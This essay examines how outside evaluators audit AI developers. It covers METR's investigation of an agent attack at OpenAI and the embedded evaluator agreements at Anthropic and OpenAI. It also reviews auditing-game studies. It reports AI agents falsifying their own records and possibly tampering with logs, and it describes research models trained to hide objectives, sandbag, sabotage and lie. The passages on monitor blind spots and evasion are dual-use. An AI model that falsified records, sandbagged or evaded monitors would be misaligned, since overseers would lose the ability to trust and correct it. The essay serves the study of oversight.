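By the end of the first visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. On the second visit, they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and found that 15 were about the attack. They looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written those 15 messages and found only 3. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6. It then repeated this check with about 300 messages and concluded that the researchers had roughly 30% of the activity.

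The team had already asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI said this would take substantial extra time, and the researchers were willing to publish with a clear warning about the gap. After these checks, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, selected with a simple search rule similar to one the team had proposed. The researchers drew another 100 messages and found the likely source of 99. One miss in 100 implies, with 95% confidence, that the transcripts covered the agents behind at least about 95% of the messages. Because some transcripts had gaps, METR estimated that they recorded a little over 90% of the activity.

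The researchers started from the messages and looked for the matching transcripts. Financial auditors do the same when they pick deliveries from a warehouse's records and look for each one in the accounts. If the researchers had started from the 285 transcripts and looked for the matching messages, they would probably have found most of them and noticed nothing wrong. Checking one set of records against another works only if both describe the same events and the company hasn't removed the same items from each.

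Because of the missing transcripts, the team did not learn until its third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records, one of the main findings of the published report. If OpenAI had hired ten more people to read the original 285 transcripts, they would have understood those transcripts better but would still not have seen most of the activity. A check that began with 15 relevant messages was probably more useful than that extra reading would have been.

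Even so, 15 messages is a very small sample. Finding 3 of them meant the true share found could be between about 4% and 48%. After OpenAI's more thorough search found 6, the share could be anywhere from 16% to 68%, so the small sample no longer proved that most of the activity was missing. The larger sample did, but OpenAI had done that work itself.

The check also had limits that a larger sample wouldn't remove. OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so the researchers would not have seen an agent that used neither the main message board nor any run in the transcripts. They knew that agents also communicated elsewhere, though their searches suggested that this was a small minority of the traffic. For the first ten days of the agreed period, which began on 26 June, they saw one transcript and no messages, and relied on OpenAI's statement that they weren't missing any critical steps.

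The agents might have altered the evidence. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough access to its systems that they could have edited or deleted messages. METR found no case where they succeeded, but couldn't rule it out. Like bank examiners, AI investigators have to worry about employees hiding records, but they also have to worry about the software under investigation tampering with them. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

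### Search, interviews and protection for staff

Searching the logs directly would help evaluators most in checking that they had all the relevant records. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and the team saw transcripts from about 1,300. With a list of every run, the researchers could have drawn their own random sample and checked whether OpenAI's search rule had missed any relevant agents. Developers have reason to resist, since logs can contain trade secrets and customers' data. As a compromise, an evaluator could write the search, watch an employee run it, and then inspect a random sample of the records it excluded.

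Employees may know facts that were never logged, or that were logged in a form outsiders wouldn't understand. In the 2025 review, METR asked to interview Anthropic staff who hadn't seen the company's answers to its checklist. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had managed only one such interview by the time it published. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers.

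One interview is weak evidence. Suppose one in ten employees with relevant knowledge could contradict a company's answer. Interviewing one of them at random would give METR a 10% chance of reaching such a person, and it would need 29 interviews for a 95% chance. If each interview took an hour, plus an hour to prepare and write up, one person would need 58 hours, or about a week and a half. METR could do fewer interviews if it, rather than the company, chose people whose work bears directly on the question.

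Employees also have to feel safe answering evaluators' questions. METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it. Anthropic said that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage. That answer is reassuring only if employees know about the policy and trust it. Developers could let staff speak to evaluators without a manager present, promise not to punish them for it, and release them from confidentiality agreements so they can do it. A company's promises may not be enough for an employee with embarrassing evidence, so legal protection would be better.

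METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers to the checklist. This would take almost no effort, and hundreds of people who know the systems could notice a mistake that a visitor would miss. One item was a request for Anthropic to confirm that it had shared all other information its researchers would consider essential for judging the limits of the model's dangerous abilities. If employees can read the answers, a company that conceals such information must either refuse to confirm the item or make a false statement that its own staff will see.

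None of this gives the evaluator power to demand an answer. On LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The reader suggested the law should require such investigations after sufficiently severe AI incidents. Legal powers would help most when a company doesn't want to cooperate. But investigators would also need enough time, because even though OpenAI cooperated, its staff took more than two weeks to assemble a nearly complete set of transcripts.

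### The effort in person-weeks

The three researchers' six days at OpenAI come to 3.6 person-weeks, at 40 hours a week. If all three also worked full time on the report until OpenAI sent its last edits on 24 August, the total was nearly 12 person-weeks. METR doesn't say how many hours it spent reviewing Anthropic's reports, so the table's figures for those reviews are estimates based on two people working half-time.

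| Engagement | People | Time | Person-weeks | What METR could not or did not verify | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | 3 | 6 days on site, with drafting until 24 August | 3.6 on site; up to about 12 in all | Records OpenAI did not supply; much of the automated analysis | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Monitoring exercise at Anthropic, 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 | Systems outside the subset tested | Not given in METR's list |
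| Monitoring exercise at OpenAI, 2026 | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 | Not given in METR's list | Not given in METR's list |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | Not given in METR's summary | 4-week assessment window, then two months to publication | Unknown | Companies' statements about how they trained their models | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw, but not block the report |
| Review of Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | "Small team" | 10 weeks | About 10, if two people worked half-time | Estimates of computing power; most checklist answers | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
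| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research, 2026 | "Small team" | 7 weeks | About 7, if two people worked half-time | Whether AI research is a good early indicator for other fields | Anthropic had a veto and did not use it |

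## Standing teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators who stay for three weeks usually leave before they can see whether the company acted on their findings. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators stay longer. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees were working inside the company, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

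### Anthropic's agreement with METR

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gives the six researchers laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessors. The article also reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment, the effort to make models do what their developers intend. Researchers in that position can hear about problems they wouldn't have known to ask about.

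Press accounts differ on what Anthropic holds back. Reuters reports that the team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. A shorter version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and UA.News both describe these as material that Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. Both descriptions could be true. The difference matters because an evaluator who has seen the architecture can consider it when judging a risk, even if they can't describe it publicly.

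Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the withheld information. In the spring, Anthropic still had a veto over METR's review of its section on automated research. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open late in the talks.

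If all six worked full time, they supplied about 42 person-weeks in the seven weeks to 4 December. They make up about a sixth of METR's August staff.

Anthropic is creating three tiers for outside evaluators, and METR's team is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Those in the third also get access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

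SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, a subject in which METR has said it lacks expertise. Anthropic has to approve publication, so a favourable review from SecureBio will be weaker evidence than one from an evaluator that could publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

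Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison fairly describes how the METR team works, but it describes the team's authority less well, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners or decide which records they may see. Reuters notes that experts worry about the independence of evaluators whom developers select.

### Can six people keep up?

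Krell, a security specialist, says six people can't audit a frontier developer, but he would still rather have the arrangement than not. He argues in Global Security Mag that evaluators with access like an employee's will have as much to read as an employee, including risk reviews, records of training runs, incident reports and test results. The team also has to design its own evaluations, so he expects it to spend "most of its capacity just keeping up". He thinks the comparison with banks works against Anthropic, because large banks get rotating teams and a process that others have examined for decades. He calls the six-person team a pilot and says the test is whether Anthropic adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

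A rough calculation supports his point about the reading. Suppose each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees writes one page a day that might interest an evaluator. At two minutes a page, reading everything would take about 177 hours a day. Six people who each spend half of an eight-hour day reading could get through 720 pages, or 14% of the total. At that pace, Anthropic would need to host about 45 evaluators to have every page read.

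The best reply to Krell is that nobody needs to read every page. A team that chooses its own questions can start from one incident report, find the training run behind it and talk to the engineer in charge. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security makes part of this case in the same round-up, saying that outsiders bring different assumptions and may ask questions that internal teams haven't considered. Even as visitors, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack followed up a handful of messages and learned that most of the relevant transcripts were missing.

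A standing team also gets repeated chances to find a fault. If it examines a random tenth of the company's safety decisions every month, a single bad decision has a 10% chance of being examined. A bad practice that recurs once a month has about a 72% chance of turning up at least once in a year (1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72). So a small permanent team is much better at finding bad habits than isolated lapses, provided it recognises them, though an isolated lapse could still cause a disaster.

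The team's presence may also change how people behave. An engineer who signs off a safety test may take more care if METR could read the record next week, even if it never does. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it at an AI developer. The team's presence could also backfire if employees stopped putting their franker discussions in writing. JPMorgan's traders broke the bank's risk limits hundreds of times even with sixty-five examiners on site.

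### Which reports came from the embedded team

A report by the embedded team would directly test either view, but METR doesn't appear to have published one by early December. Its publications since the announcement either came from elsewhere or have origins that METR hasn't specified.

| METR publication | Date in 2026 | Evidence used | Embedded team's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's section on misaligned models | 20 October | Anthropic's August risk report | Not stated, but it appeared five days after the announcement |
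| Test of OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | 22 October | Three weeks of testing at OpenAI | No |
| Study of research acceleration at Anthropic | 5 November | Internal data and interviews | No, according to Anthropic |
| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research | 5 November | The same study, and a private version of the risk report | No, if Anthropic's statement covers the whole study |
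| Update on model capabilities | 20 November | Tests of public models | No sign of it |

The first row is the least certain. METR lists the October review as external, like its earlier reviews, which took seven to ten weeks. So most of the work was probably done before Anthropic announced the team, though the six may already have had access.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, wrote that METR's acceleration study is separate from the embedded arrangement and began well before it. The two are easy to confuse because they took place over roughly the same period and METR had a great deal of access for the study. The study is still the closest available evidence of what a small team can learn inside a willing company.

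### METR's study of research acceleration

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI, and whether anything would soon slow it down. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Thezvi quotes METR's list of the evidence, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training methods, computing power, headcount, code changes, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed key employees about 15 times. These interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance but excluded particularly sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

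Anthropic's staff did a good deal of the work. Two employees, whom METR believed to be the company's best-informed researchers on the subject, met the team frequently, collected data and helped with the analysis. Counting only METR's researchers therefore understates the labour behind the study. METR also depended on Anthropic for the data and some of the analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

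METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training hadn't caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, if Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, it would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. The two figures can be reconciled. Suppose researchers spend half of a project's time working and the other half waiting for computers. If AI makes the work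 12 times faster and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes 54% as long, a speedup of only 1.85 times.

Inside access raised METR's estimate slightly. Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released, three of which had finished training between July and October. The earlier figure is still well within METR's interval. A team of sixty outside the company wouldn't have had data on the unreleased models. Thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could still have attributed the change to a single jump, and that the internal models make this explanation hard to sustain.

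According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which suggests that it followed the evidence. But this wasn't a hard test of METR's independence, since a company preparing to sell shares may not mind an outside report that its products are improving twice as fast.

In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat, METR also judged that the public risk report understated the acceleration then under way. METR could judge this because it had seen the private version of the report and much of the data behind it.

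Some of the uncertainty comes from the index, which measures tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the improvement in research ability. The earlier pace that METR used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. METR was least sure about the future. It saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

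Krell could fairly point to those changes of mind. After eleven weeks on one subject, with the company's help, the team still thought it might be missing something important. Fifteen interviews are also too few for METR to be fairly sure of reaching someone from the one in ten employees who might contradict it. That would take about thirty.

On the whole, though, the study supports the reply to Krell. METR took a narrow question, got answers it could defend and found a fault in the company's public account, without reading most of what Anthropic's employees wrote. The public can't learn from the study whether Anthropic's security is good or its safeguards work, but METR didn't claim otherwise.

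### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check most of this themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show competitors how to achieve it and so increase the risks that worry METR.

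That concern is reasonable, and it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say which findings depended on redacted evidence. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

A second team with the same access could have helped readers by repeating the analysis and reporting whether it agreed, without publishing any secrets. Adding researchers to the original team wouldn't have helped them. Another remedy, proposed by the journalist Kelsey Piper and supported by Thezvi, is for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

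The embedded team has better written terms than the acceleration study had. For that study, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. Its agreement with the embedded team limits redactions to defined categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, and the efficiency of training methods doesn't obviously fit these. Readers will learn how narrow the categories are when the team first wants to publish something that Anthropic considers valuable to a competitor.

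### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI divided its work among four organisations, each with its own subject and terms. The estimates in the table assume everyone works full time.

| Organisation | People and time | Person-weeks | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 6 people for four months | About 100 | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
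| METR | Unknown | Unknown | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | 6 for each person, then about 8 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Unknown | Unknown | Models' internal computations during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

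Apollo's is the largest engagement with a known size, at more than eight times the upper estimate for the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo will assess four claims, as thezvi reports from its announcement:

- training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests and deliberate attacks don't draw out such behaviour;
- models haven't attempted it during internal use;
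- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

A quarter of Apollo's time is about 1,000 hours for each claim. The third claim is the hardest to confirm, because one counterexample would refute it. At half an hour each, Apollo could read 2,000 transcripts of OpenAI's agents in that time. If it picked them at random and found no attempted subversion, the 3/p rule would exclude only rates above about 1 in 670. If the agents had run a million tasks and attempted subversion in 1,000 of them, there would be a 14% chance that the sample included none of those attempts. Apollo will therefore have to depend on automated readers and on the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have already flagged.

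Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a colleague switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can report this if the logs show it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat the engineer's account.

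The rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken about a system that somebody else runs, and it is easier to hold a company to a formal statement than to a casual remark. But it gives OpenAI the most control over facts that exist only in people's memories, and inside access is supposed to be especially good at uncovering those facts.

OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can redact evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. It can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

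METR's assignment covers one training run. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, and the model may learn to cheat or deceive if that earns the reward. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample saved versions of the model from different stages of training, records of the model's attempts, and records of what the monitors flagged. Within the run, METR will set its own priorities and revise its searches as it learns more. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't do this because they couldn't search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have also agreed in principle on a second, wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled what it will cover.

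Transluce will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and whether they miss important kinds of behaviour. If the follow-on goes ahead, Transluce will also learn how the results influence decisions to release a model, which would bring the review closer to an audit of the company's conduct.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. It will use its own software to monitor training and help fix unwanted behaviour. Thezvi thinks this looks like contract work for OpenAI. The description supports that view, since a team that helps improve a model is poorly placed to judge it. The work may still make the models safer.

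### The dispute over Altman's pledge

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, say the November agreements fall well short of that promise. Korbak called it "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Balesni recalled evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already made the commitment.

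Both have reason to be critical, because OpenAI had recently fired them and a third safety researcher. Thezvi reports that the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. The firings may also make remaining employees more cautious with the new assessors, regardless of what the agreements permit. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows how such arrangements work in practice.

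Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a manager would have to accept that the company would hear about it. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms are based on the announced terms.

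OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can seek formal statements about what they learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI called the agreements a first phase. OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, in which OpenAI promised independent assessments of its safety controls.

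The critics are right that this access shouldn't be described as like an employee's, since employees can use Slack and talk to colleagues without permission. OpenAI could still be telling the truth when it calls this a first phase. The best signs are the follow-on with Transluce and the second assessment with METR, but both are only planned so far.

None of the four organisations will check in their initial assessments whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, though thezvi considers this the main job of an embedded evaluator. A few people could do it, because comparing a company's promises with its records takes less labour than searching a training run, but they would need to see internal decisions and talk freely to the people who made them. Apollo's six people may therefore learn little about how OpenAI makes decisions, even if they learn a great deal about its models.

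Pressure for more disclosure continued after the agreements. Thezvi's *AI #197* reported on 4 December that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a second essay on pacing AI development, with a five-part proposal for legislation. OpenAI had also released figures on how well successive base models predict text, which outsiders can use to follow its progress without being on site. In the week OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order OpenAI to hand over records and make its employees testify, which none of the four assessors can do.

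## Experiments: what access, computing power and automation can replace

Researchers can measure how often audits miss faults by planting a fault in a model and giving the model to people or software that don't know what the fault is. They can then count how often these auditors find the fault, and how often they report one in a harmless model. Such experiments are the best evidence on whether a small team can make up for its size with better access or more automation, though none of those below compared a small team with a larger one.

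### Trading access for data

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from each of three resources:

- access, meaning how far the auditor can see into the model, from its answers alone to its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the input and the answer;
- data, the number of queries or transcripts the auditor can use;
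- compute, the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network trained to do the audit.

They trained probes with many combinations of the three and scored each probe on cases it hadn't seen. They repeated this for three audit tasks.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two classes) with gaps of different sizes. The probe had to estimate each classifier's gap from its answers to between 4 and 100 queries.

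Another task was to catch a developer who cheats during the audit. When the auditor submits a case, the developer returns the model's answer to a different case, chosen to look plausible. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task, and the probe had to tell substituted answers from honest ones.

The remaining task was to detect lies by four language models, versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model sometimes had instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had those instructions and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

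For substituted answers and lies, the score is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Task | Gain from more access | Gain from more data | Gain from a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (fall in average error) | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is fairly large | 0.02 to 0.10 |
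| Substituted answers (rise in score) | About 0.19 on average, starting from 0.50 | Useful up to about 100 queries per model | Little, except for the smallest probes |
| Lies (rise in score) | 0.13 from one hidden layer, then 0.01 or less from each further layer | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an outsider can measure it by asking enough questions. But when answers have been substituted, a bare "yes" or "no" could belong to either input, and without further access the probe did no better than guessing, however many answers it was given.

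The results for lies come closest to giving an exchange rate between access and labelled transcripts. On average, a probe with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while a probe with no access to hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. At two minutes each, labelling 100 transcripts by hand would take a little over three hours, and labelling 3,000 would take 100 hours. Access to one layer would therefore save one person about two and a half weeks of work. The best result, 0.98, required both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts. The rate also depended on the model, because on Mistral more data could make up for the missing layers.

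But these probes worked well only on the kind of lie they were trained on. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge of a subject to a user who has stated a harmful purpose. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts usually made the probes slightly worse on unfamiliar lies, probably because they learned details specific to the familiar ones. An evaluator at a frontier developer won't know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so the saving of two and a half weeks may not be real.

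Goyal and colleagues suggest that audit rules should specify all three resources together, and that an auditor who is refused access could negotiate for more data instead. That trade would work well for a fairness audit, but the extra data would not help an auditor detect substituted answers.

The study provides no direct evidence about headcount, because the researchers didn't vary the number of auditors. The "compute" they studied is also much narrower than the computing power evaluators say they lack. An ordinary laptop can train the largest probe for detecting lies, which had about 30,000 parameters, whereas evaluating a frontier model may require running the model itself thousands of times. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs. Access went no further than hidden layers, so the results can't show what an auditor gains from training data, internal documents or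 conversations with staff.

### People looking for planted faults

In a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded it, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. The team that failed could only question the model through an API, the connection that outside customers use, while a successful team had the model's weights and training data.

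The likely reason is that a model can learn to deny its objective, but traces of what it learned remain in the training data and in its internal computations. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, supports this explanation. When software agents played the same game, the most important tools searched the training data or examined the model's internals.

Still, only one team worked without such access, and it might have been less skilled or less lucky. Researchers can't settle this by rerunning the game with the same people, who now know the answer. Anthropic also says that auditors vary in skill and that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for a statistically meaningful result.

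Better access didn't guarantee success in a harder game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could spot sandbagging, where a model scores below its real ability on a test. Three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and three or four others had to identify the sandbaggers. In a practice round with simple models, the evaluators had 40 person-hours and missed one of the two sandbaggers.

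In the main game, the opposing team tried hard to mislead the evaluators. After 160 person-hours, the evaluators had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed a sandbagger and accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but that brought them to only two correct out of five, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Taylor and colleagues credit the improvement to the permission to train, so the extra time alone might have achieved little.

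The 240 hours equal six person-weeks, as much effort as the two-person test of OpenAI's monitoring system, which did find real weaknesses. The testers at OpenAI only had to find some faults, while the evaluators in the game also had to clear the harmless models. False accusations also matter in practice, because a developer that delays a safe release over one will be less willing to act on the next warning.

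This game may be harder than a typical audit, because people built the models to fool the evaluators. An accidental fault could be easier to detect. One team of evaluators and ten models across both rounds were also too few to estimate a general detection rate.

A game in January 2026 had a much better result. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. One person, working with an automated auditor, classified all five correctly within two hours. The job probably took hours instead of weeks mainly because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The person, Samuel Bowman, also knew what a model's normal faults look like, because he does similar work before Anthropic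 releases one.

### How well automated auditors work

Bowman's automated auditor was a version of Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. To use it, a person writes a short description of a situation. An AI model, the auditor, then talks to the model under test, playing the user and simulating the surrounding software. A second model, the judge, scores the transcript for signs of trouble such as deception.

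In the sabotage game, this process produced about 2,100 transcripts. At half an hour each, one person would have needed 1,050 hours to read them, so Bowman read some with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues say this reading was essential, because the software's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The software had almost always detected the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when combining thousands of them. The harmless models also misbehaved occasionally, which made their average scores look like the saboteurs'. An evaluator with little time should therefore read the worst transcripts before looking at the averages.

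Anthropic's 2025 agents had mixed results without such help. A single agent solved the hidden-objective game 13% of the time. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another program combined their findings. Four agents would have been enough to reach 43% if their attempts were independent and the program always identified a correct answer. The agents may have repeated one another's mistakes, or the program may have missed correct answers. Anthropic notes that the agents tended to fix on early ideas. It had also used the same game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

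Agents did better on narrower jobs. One agent wrote tests for a specified behaviour, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another looked broadly for anything worrying and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

*AuditBench* is a larger trial. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a slight bias towards Russia's interests, and then trained them not to disclose it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another AI model write a wide range of prompts.

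The agent did much worse when the planted behaviour was harder to expose. Its average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. White-box tools raised average success on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made the results slightly worse on models trained more strongly against confessing. So access to a model's internals, which seems to have mattered a great deal in the 2025 game, sometimes distracted the agent here.

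Part of the problem was that the agent used its tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs where one tool was available, the agent never used it. A white-box tool meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. When the agent could read Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions of its own and spent much of its effort on possible faults Petri had flagged. A person in a hurry could easily do the same. These results suggest that an evaluator needs engineers who can turn raw access into usable tools, and time to test those tools on models with known faults.

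The headline rates also leave out the considerable human work of checking the agent's guesses. The agent could submit ten guesses about each model, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right, so even a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. If a person needs a day to check each guess, checking all ten for one model will take two working weeks. With the best tool, all ten guesses were wrong in 42% of runs, and in those runs the two weeks of checking would turn up no correct guess.

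A newer or larger model would probably do better than Haiku 4.5. But *AuditBench* may have been easier than real audits, since faults added through narrow extra training can leave clearer traces in a model than faults that develop during ordinary training.

### Shared blind spots and borrowed tools

An AI auditor may overlook the same faults as the model it audits, especially if the same company trained both. In a small test of this in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), five models from three companies judged the same transcripts, and GPT-5 rated several of OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Anthropic describes the evidence of such bias as slight. Individual judges were also not perfectly consistent. When the same judge scored transcripts twice, the correlation was typically between 0.75 and 0.85.

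Evaluators can reduce the bias by using models from several companies. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), models from Anthropic and OpenAI conducted the audits, and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each judged every transcript. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, partly because methods used only inside one company can develop blind spots. But the companies train their models on similar text with similar methods, so the models probably all share some blind spots. In May 2026, Anthropic released a set of transcripts that exploit the blind spots of leading AI monitors. Evaluators could use it to check their own automated readers for known weaknesses.

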